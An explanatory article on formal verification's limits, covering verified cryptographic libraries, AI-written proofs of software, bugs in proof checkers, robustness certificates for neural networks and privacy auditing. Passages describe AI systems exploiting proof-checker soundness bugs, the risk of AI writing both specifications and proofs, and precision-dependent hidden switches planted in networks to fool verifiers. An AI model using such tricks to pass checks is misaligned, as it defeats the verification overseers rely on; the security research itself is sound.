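In 2016 Paterson, who helped build several of the wider models, said of secure connections in general that "it's not clear we're getting any better at it". He and Albrecht still urge buyers to demand theorems, because a theorem rules out large classes of attacks at once. But they avoid the phrase "proof of security", which people tend to take to mean that a system is simply secure.

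Extending a model has drawbacks too, because a larger model needs a longer proof, with more places for a mistake. Bäumer and colleagues estimate that finding Terrapin automatically would require a model that includes the handshake, the encrypted channel, the counters and even the messages that do nothing. Earlier researchers had analysed the handshake and the channel separately, which kept their models small. The 2012 framework for fragmented encryption, which theorists built in response to the 2009 attack, contained an error that nobody reported until 2016.

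## Do machine-checked proofs of code make attack testing unnecessary?

A computer can check a proof that is too long for people to read, and the proof can be about the code that runs, not just the design. Testers who have attacked programs with such proofs have found hardly any errors in the parts that the proofs cover, but many in the parts around them, including specifications, compilers, and the software that checks the proofs. Testers can therefore stop looking for errors in the parts that are covered, but they still have to test the rest.

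### From the specification to the chip

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program correctly encrypts messages with the scheme (r, F_k(r) XOR m). Getting from this intention to a working device takes six steps:

1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language.
2. A tool translates the source code into a mathematical description that a proof can refer to.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that this description meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. Many checkers leave the final decision to a small core, the kernel, so that errors elsewhere in the checker do no harm.
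4. A compiler turns the source code into machine instructions.
5. The running program calls on other software, such as the operating system and the language's runtime, which hands out memory and reads files.
6. A processor executes the instructions.

The checker examines only the proof. The specification, translation tool, checker, compiler, runtime, operating system and processor make up the trusted base. If any of these has a fault, the program may misbehave even though the proof is valid.

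Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving the compiler correct, or by proving statements about the machine instructions directly so that the proof doesn't rely on the compiler. The second approach adds a formal description of the processor to the trusted base. The specification always stays in the trusted base, because no proof can show that a specification describes what people need.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on HACL*, a library of cryptographic algorithms that Firefox and Linux use. Researchers verified 245,000 lines of source code, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the generated code to different kinds of computer. In nine years of use, the researchers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs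 in the 1,800 unverified lines, usually by running the library on machines the developers had not tested.

### Early tests of verified systems

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

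One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. It also found that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on how large a number fits into a certain instruction. But in about six years of processor time, it found no bugs in the verified stages that optimise the code, although all the other compilers had bugs in theirs.

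Pedro Fonseca and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2017 for distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, and most were where verified code meets unverified code. One system could return inconsistent data if the network delivered a packet twice, as real networks sometimes do.

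### The dispute over libcrux

These results suggest that testers can leave the verified core alone, provided that somebody has actually checked its proof. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether this was true of libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, where Karthikeyan Bhargavan is chief research scientist. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. (The paper calls the company "CE Labs".)

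Nine of the thirteen are in code that nobody had verified. One, a mistake about the order in which a computer stores bytes, caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects conversations against quantum computers. Another is in a 32-bit counter that hpke-rs uses to give each message a fresh nonce. After 2^32 messages, the counter returns to zero without warning and hpke-rs starts reusing nonces. As with a repeated r, this can reveal the messages, and with some ciphers it also lets the attacker forge new ones.

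Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published the first of these findings. He argued that a proof covers only the verified modules, that the company documents which modules those are, and that everything else needs as much review and testing as any other software. He had introduced one of the bugs himself, in fallback code that never ran on the modern machines he used for testing. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

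Kobeissi's company then looked for some. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports two errors in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. The easiest to follow concerns rounding. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits. To turn a shortened number x back into an approximation of the original, the receiver computes

> 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number.

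To round the result of dividing by N, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then discard the remainder. Here N is 2^d, so the program should add 2^(d−1). The specification instead adds 1664, which is correct for the reverse step, where the program divides by 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

The code itself uses the correct formula. Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would only have shown that the code matches the wrong definition. This seems mistaken, since nobody can prove that the code computes a function that it does not compute. An attempt to finish the proof would have got stuck and exposed the error. (The company also states that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input at all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. At d = 11 it often agrees, for example at x = 0.)

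The error survived because the checker was set to accept the relevant part of the proof without checking it. The checker also accepted, unchecked, the false proof that all numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit. That proof belongs to a module that takes a long time to check, and the project's default settings skip such modules. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the check on, although a status page listed the module as fully verified. In his reply, Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository must pass verification again.

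Kobeissi later counted one more error of this kind, a wrong specification of multiplication in the signature scheme ML-DSA. The project assumed this specification for code that uses certain Intel instructions, so the proofs about that code relied on a false statement.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cryspen develops verified software and Symbolic Software sells audits. But the code is public, so anyone can confirm the errors. Bhargavan's claim about the running code mostly holds, because the code was correct at both points where the ML-KEM specification was wrong. Kobeissi has the stronger argument about labelling, because calling a module "verified" gives users no evidence that it is correct if nobody runs its proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the difference between the projects to how they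 document the scope of their proofs and whether they rerun the proofs automatically.

The translation from code to mathematics, which libcrux does with a tool called hax, can also fail. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five pieces of deliberately flawed cryptographic code that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning. In some of them, the mathematical description differs from what the code does, so a proof about the description wouldn't apply to the code. In another, the description is accurate but can't express the property that matters. These are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux, but they show that a malicious contributor could hide a weakness in code that then passes verification.

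Other verified projects have had similar surprises. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The review describes gaps that people discovered only later, as well as limits the developers already knew about.

### Fuzzing a verified program

A test of lean-zip, a program for compressing files, examined both the verified code and the software underneath it. The program is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and AI agents produced the code and its proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved." One of its main theorems states that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

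> decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem alone guarantees less than it may seem to. A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and when decompressing would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker might send a file that no ordinary compressor would produce. Protection against memory errors on such files comes mainly from the Lean language.

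In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan describes attacking the program with a Claude agent. Gopinathan first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up. The agent then spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, which feed a program enormous numbers of automatically varied inputs and watch for crashes. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code but had found two bugs elsewhere.

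The more serious one was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit processor keeps only the remainder of such a sum after division by 2^64. A ZIP file can falsely claim to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes, and then

> 24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23,

which leaves 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast amount of data into them, which can overwrite neighbouring memory. A file of 156 bytes is enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so other verified programs written in Lean could have been vulnerable too.

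The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had written any theorems about. The code allocates as much memory as the archive's stated size requires without checking that size, so a large enough number crashes the program. The ordinary unzip tool avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual size of the file.

### Turning tests into proofs

Proofs have a clear advantage with bugs that need very unusual inputs, because fuzzers can miss them. Google's OSS-Fuzz project has fuzzed open-source libraries continuously for years, using short test programs that pass an input to a library and report a failure if it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used these tests as specifications. Claude had to prove that the program would not crash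 on any input, rather than try many of them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs for 123 libraries. They show that each program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Rocq, an established proof checker, verified them, so nobody had to read them all.

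An attempted proof gets stuck wherever the program can fail, so the project also found bugs, including some that fuzzing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several. An image decoder failed only on inputs of about 64 megabytes and when more than two gigabytes of memory were available. Fuzzers rarely trigger such a failure because they usually use small inputs, which run quickly. A counter in a decompression routine could drop below zero and make the program write outside its own memory. Another error appeared only if the program opened and closed files in a certain order. Claude repaired bugs it found and then proved the repaired code safe.

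Anthropic states that the guarantee is narrow. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most computers and phones have Intel-compatible or Arm processors, for which compilers produce different instructions, so the proofs do not directly cover the copies of these libraries that most people use. The proven property is also weak, because an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy it as long as it didn't crash.

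### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind set out to prove much more about a single piece of software, libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. In November 2026 it presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had spent four weeks verifying the library. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol as Signal. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover the exchange that starts a conversation and the mechanism that keeps changing the keys afterwards. They show that messages stay confidential, that the two parties can authenticate each other, and that an attacker who briefly obtains the keys gains only limited access.

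Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes two main layers of the work. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled instructions behave as that reasoning requires. This closes the kind of gap that broke Bluetooth pairing, where the proof and the standard computed the six digits differently.

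ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that humans and AI models wrote the specifications together and that experts reviewed every one. To test whether the system could recognise insecure code, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of libsignal. In both cases, the system proved the altered version insecure. This was a sensible check, because a specification that accepts everything would have failed it. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers already knew about both. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the current version.

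Some press accounts make the result sound more sweeping than it is. Tom's Hardware calls it a complete formal proof and describes earlier verified programs as "bulletproof". Libnanews gives a more careful account of the scope:

- The proofs are about libsignal as compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, not about every version of the Signal app.
- They assume that the low-level cryptographic components do what they should. The libcrux bug that caused decryption failures in Signal was in a component of this kind, so a similar bug might escape these proofs.
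- They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which people have to trust.

The 26,000 lines are about 0.4% of the 6.5 million, so reviewing them is far more realistic than reading the proofs. But there are still enough of them that a reviewer could overlook a wrong constant like the one in libcrux.

The four weeks also leave out some of the work that made the result possible. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that Signal had already verified smaller portions of the code, and that Google would not disclose the cost. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind does not want AI systems to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to sitting an exam that you wrote yourself. The checker would accept a valid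 proof even if the goal were useless.

### When the checker is wrong

Since nobody can read millions of lines of proof, users depend on the checker to catch mistakes. In July 2026, people found two bugs in Lean's kernel that could make it accept a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "this program is secure", so bugs like these could let the checker accept a security proof for an insecure program.

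Patrick Hulin found the earlier of the two with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker has to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. An attacker who can do that already has cruder ways to cheat, according to the release notes of 22 July from Lean (2026). The tool recommended for checking proofs from strangers, comparator, was not vulnerable.

The other bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof.

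Three days later, Gopinathan traced the trick to the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The flaw was in how the kernel handles data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. For some of these types, the kernel skipped part of its checks. The developers published a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

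A second checker, nanoda, did not contain the same bug and should have caught the error. But according to Lean's (2026) notes for the repaired version, Kumar's demonstration also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. Running two checkers protects well against honest mistakes, because the same mistake would have to get through both. It protects less well against an attacker, who can study each checker separately and write one proof that exploits a bug in each. AI systems make this easier. De Moura commented that the problem would keep happening because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

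Users can recover from a bug in a proof checker's kernel more easily than from most security failures. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs, and any that depended on the bug will fail.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different problem, in which the kernel was not at fault. Lean's kernel normally checks every step of a calculation, but with native_decide, a shortcut for long calculations, it accepts the result of running compiled code. The compiled code for one function, which cuts a piece out of a text, did not match the function's mathematical definition. When the function is asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits proved the first result in the normal way and the second with native_decide.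 The two results contradict each other, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction in a few lines.

A reader can guard against this problem without waiting for a fix. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list shows whether the proof uses native_decide. If it does, the reader can reject the proof. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, reject such proofs. The list would not reveal a bug in the kernel.

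Some results are hard to obtain without the shortcut. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) took about 478,000 processor-hours to show that this kind of matrix multiplication needs 23 individual multiplications. The researchers acknowledge that the shortcut makes the result less certain, because the proof relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library, as well as the kernel. Lean also does not check that the compiled code comes from the current definitions. In a small experiment with out-of-date compiled code, the researchers got Lean to accept a contradiction.

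As a precaution, they used ordinary testing on part of the proof's trusted base. They picked 744 parts of the calculation, about one percent, to repeat with a method that avoids some of these components. That method was up to 200 times slower, so they repeated only 382 of the parts, mostly the smaller ones.

### Attacking the trusted base

Testers can look for bugs in the trusted base directly, and language models are helping them do so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) reports new bugs in several components that other software depends on for its safety. One was in the Rust compiler, which Bhargavan lists among the things libcrux users must trust. Another was in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system. This part, like Lean's kernel, is a checker that others rely on.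 The tests also found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that ensures a computer starts only with approved software. The flaw could let the chip run an unapproved version of that software during an update.

The same work shows how much a specification helps testers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, all of them violations of some rule that the program was supposed to follow. In one set of trials the model had to work out the rule for itself, and in the other the researchers supplied it:

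| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

Newer models recognised many of the older bugs when asked about them without the code, so the totals probably overstate how many unknown bugs they would find. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gap between the columns, because both used the same model and bugs. Giving the model the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review and made informal proof the most successful method. Most programs have no such written rules, so writing a specification makes testing more effective even if nobody completes the proof.

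## What does a robustness certificate for a neural network guarantee?

A robustness certificate proves that a neural network gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of a particular image. This is more modest than proving that the network does its task correctly, which would require a complete specification of the task. Nobody can write one for most of the tasks people give to neural networks. For example, no formula defines which images show a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats.

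Researchers want a robustness certificate because attackers can make adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. To train a network, engineers compute how a small change to each of its weights would affect its errors, then adjust the weights to reduce those errors. An attacker can use nearly the same computation to find how to change each pixel of an image to cause an error. The altered image often looks identical to the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that most training methods meant to prevent this later failed against stronger attacks, so some researchers turned to defences with proofs.

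A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Most certificates measure the distance between two images as either the largest change to any single number (the maximum distance) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean distance).

### Following the numbers through the network

One way to get a certificate is to calculate how far the network's output can move. Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A verifier can do the same arithmetic with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose two inputs, a and b, can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron that computes a + b then outputs between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does one that computes a − b + 1. The verifier computes these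 ranges layer by layer until the last layer, which gives each label a score. If the lowest possible score of the chosen label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change to the input can change the network's choice of label.

These ranges are safe but often too wide. If the next neuron subtracts the second result from the first, the ranges allow anything from −0.4 to 0.4. The true result is 2b − 1, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The computed range is wider because the verifier treats the two results as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The extra width builds up over many layers, so a verifier of this kind may fail to certify a network that is robust.

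Exact verifiers avoid this by checking the negative and positive cases of a neuron's total separately. They end with either a proof or a counterexample, but each neuron whose total could be negative or positive can double the number of cases. Many current verifiers compute ranges first and split cases only where the ranges are not enough to decide the answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what such tools now attempt. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies ordinary photographs, and some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition also includes two vision transformers, a newer design that is harder to verify. Their designers limited these networks to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and the networks label only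 about 60% of a standard set of small images correctly. The tools have 100 seconds to show that changing every number in an image by up to 1/255, one grey level, does not change the label.

Another approach is to limit in advance how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Suppose the sign of a single score decides between two labels, and moving the input by some distance changes the score by at most K times that distance. An input with score f(x) then keeps its label within a distance of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid K, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a K of 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network from steps that never increase distances, so K is 1, and they have trained versions with one and two billion parameters.

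### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network, because the proof doesn't look inside it. The user makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and takes the label that the network gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority label stays the same for every change with a Euclidean distance below

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

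Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

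> R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to picture with two labels. When the attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The attacker wins if more than half the cloud lands where the network gives the other label. Cohen and colleagues show that the boundary most favourable to the attacker is flat and at right angles to the direction of the move. If 99% of the cloud starts on the right side of such a boundary, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations away, or 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. The attacker has to move the image at least that far. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger distance from p_A and p_B alone, since the network might have this worst-case boundary.

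Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the user estimates it by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks. Unlike the result for failed attacks, this one also covers attackers with new ideas, because the user draws the samples at random from a known distribution and the theorem turns the estimate into a statement about every small change. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying larger distances takes many runs. At the same confidence, a distance of 4σ requires about 100,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ requires about ten million.

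### How far is 1.16?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who changes them all equally and stays within a distance of 1.16 can change each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one grey level (about 0.004). Changing the 7,500 numbers in a square of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.5 each produces a distance of 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. A sticker on a road sign could easily make a change this large, and the certificate doesn't cover it.

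Even distances of this size are hard to certify. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model both labels correctly and certifies to a given distance. These are results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Model | Euclidean distance | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
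| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Two billion parameters, 2026 (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Two billion parameters, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 2026 model scores lower than the 2019 one at a distance of 1, but its certificates hold with certainty and don't require thousands of noisy copies. Smoothing has improved too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a distance of 1.5 by combining noise with limited layers. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that use an image-generating diffusion model still certify the most on ImageNet, but they take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

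Results are better on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. A 512-million-parameter model by Hu and colleagues, trained with additional generated images, labels 92.7% of the images correctly and certifies 81.7% to a distance of 0.14 and 55.8% to 0.42. Progress is slower for the standard networks that verifiers check by tracking ranges of values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improves on the previous best results for these networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

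### Certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who doesn't need to stay within the certified distance can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrates this with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in total but smooth, and similar in all three colour channels, so they resemble a shift in lighting. The attack also searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. In one case, the smoothed classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook and certified the result.

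On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified distance was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attack images, so the altered images looked more trustworthy than the originals. The attack did less well on ImageNet, where the averages at the same σ were 0.61 for natural images and 0.38 for attack images. But to save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found stronger certificates.

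They also attacked networks certified by following ranges. For changes of up to 8/255 per number, these networks correctly labelled and certified about 28% of natural images on average, but certified a wrong label for about 33% of the attack images.

This does not contradict the theorems. The certificate for "hook" is true, because every image close to the altered one does get that label. As with the server that decrypts altered ciphertexts, the attacker has done something the rules of the game do not cover.

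### Rounding errors

Certificates can also fail inside the stated distance. Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round after nearly every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find adversarial examples that an exact verifier, MIPVerify, had ruled out:

1. They darkened a natural image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
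2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label.
3. They made tiny random adjustments to the result, on the order of one ten-millionth per number, until rounding errors tipped the network over.

The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, which paired each of 64 images with five standard ways of computing the same network. It worked on half the images when the network used the Winograd method, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately.

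The attack depends on images at the edge of what the verifier accepts, which an attacker has to construct. CROWN, a verifier that computes conservative ranges, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but did not certify any of the darkened images. Its looseness gave it some protection, but when Jia and Rinard could also design the network, their attack worked against CROWN too.

Jia and Rinard warn that claiming a slightly smaller distance than the one verified, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, guarantees nothing, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify the rounding errors. They suggest using verifiers that round every bound in the safe direction, or restricting networks to numbers coarse enough to eliminate rounding errors.

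### The verified network and the deployed one

Safe rounding in the verifier doesn't solve the whole problem, because the computer that runs the network also rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The result also depends on the order of addition, which can vary with the processor, the software library, or the number of images processed together.

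Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it would behave normally on some computers and give wrong answers on others. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the library PyTorch, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them ten at a time.

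They then gave four such networks to eight verifiers. Every verifier detected one of the switches but missed at least two. One of the two that they all missed did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the proofs more than a practical danger. The other, which responds to precision, did activate.

This attack requires someone to plant the switch, so it mainly concerns people who accept networks from suppliers they don't trust. For them, a certificate is worth little unless it covers the arithmetic of the machine they will use. Szász and colleagues think a verifier could feasibly cover it if that machine always adds numbers in the same known order, but they don't provide one.

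The competition organisers have also had to deal with rounding. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right. Since 2026, the altered input has to obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 10^-4 still earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. This is a compromise, because Ladner and colleagues admit that their reference software rounds too.

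They also test the verifiers by attack. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In one set of tasks, about 18% of the images have known adversarial examples, so a claimed proof that one of these images is robust reveals an error in the tool.

### Are certificates security theatre?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make models secure and may even make them less so. Their argument has five main premises:

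1. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same. It does not establish that the label is correct.
2. Users don't know the true label of an image they receive, and altered images can have certificates too. A certificate therefore can't tell them whether someone has altered the image. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer gets a certificate for everything.
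3. A certificate covers one kind of distance, but attackers can choose changes that this distance measures badly, such as a rotation.
4. Certificates help attackers by showing them where they need not search.
5. Words like "guaranteed" suggest complete protection, so operators may neglect other precautions.

They conclude that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security".

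The first two premises are correct, but they matter less than they seem to. If an attacker starts from a photograph that the network labels correctly and certifies to a distance of 1, and changes it by less than 1, the label stays correct, whatever certificate the altered image gets. The useful guarantee therefore comes from the certified accuracy on natural images. For 37% of the test images, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 cannot cause the 2019 smoothing model to make an error. The other 63% have no such guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker with a known limit cannot change labels certified to that limit.

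The fourth premise has some experimental support. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to find very small harmful changes to inputs. It succeeded 74% more often than comparable attacks, and the median change was over 10% smaller. But these changes still lie outside the certified distance. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. That would help little against someone who has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates, and by Kerckhoffs's principle a defence should hold even against such an attacker.

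The fifth premise is about people. Cullen and colleagues support it by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. The premise is plausible, but they have no data on operators of certified models. Overconfidence is also a reason to state the distance and certified accuracy next to the word "certified", rather than to give up certificates.

A valid certificate does, however, rule out every attack in its region, including those nobody has invented, which no test can do. Within a distance of 1.16, an attacker can pick 87,000 of the image's 150,528 numbers and change each by one grey level or leave it alone, which gives at least 2^87,000 different images. Testers could never try them all, but the certificate covers every one, so even a better search method would find no error among them.

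I find the third premise the most serious problem. When strangers supply the images, the certified region is tiny, and an attacker can simply go outside it. The distance makes more sense when it describes a real limit, such as the error of a sensor. For example, the verification competition includes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. For these networks, the tools try to prove that the estimate changes little if between 2 and 16 of the input values are off by 5% to 40%.

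Researchers can also certify other kinds of change. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers attackers who can alter one patch of an image as much as they like, and certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of test samples at a patch size of 96. Such a certificate could cover the 50 by 50 square far outside the smoothing radius, but not faint changes spread over the whole image. An operator who expects both kinds of attack therefore needs a certificate for each, and has to test for anything that neither covers.

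## How can an attack test a proven privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much one person's data can affect an algorithm's output. An auditor can attack the algorithm and use the success rate to calculate a minimum for that effect. If the minimum exceeds the limit, the claimed guarantee is false. Auditors have found serious errors this way in software whose designers had proved it private.

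### The guarantee

Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure, that turns a dataset into an output. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets x and x' that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

> P[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x') is in S] + δ.

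If ε and δ are both zero, the output has the same distribution with or without the person, so it reveals nothing about whether they took part. Ignoring δ, one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by up to about 10% at ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by up to nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ has to be tiny, because an algorithm could publish the entire database with probability δ and still meet the definition, as de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*.

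DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee. In ordinary training, an unusual example can cause a large adjustment to the network's weights and leave a visible trace in the finished model. DP-SGD shrinks any example's adjustment that exceeds a fixed length, a step called clipping. It then combines the adjustments from a batch of examples and adds random noise in proportion to that length. Each training step still leaks a little information, and a calculation called privacy accounting combines the leaks from all the steps into a proven upper limit on ε.

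### Deriving the test

A membership inference attack looks at a trained model and guesses whether a certain record was in the training data. Suppose x contains the record and x' does not, and let S be the set of all models for which the attack answers "in". The probability on the left of the definition is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR). So for every attack,

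> TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

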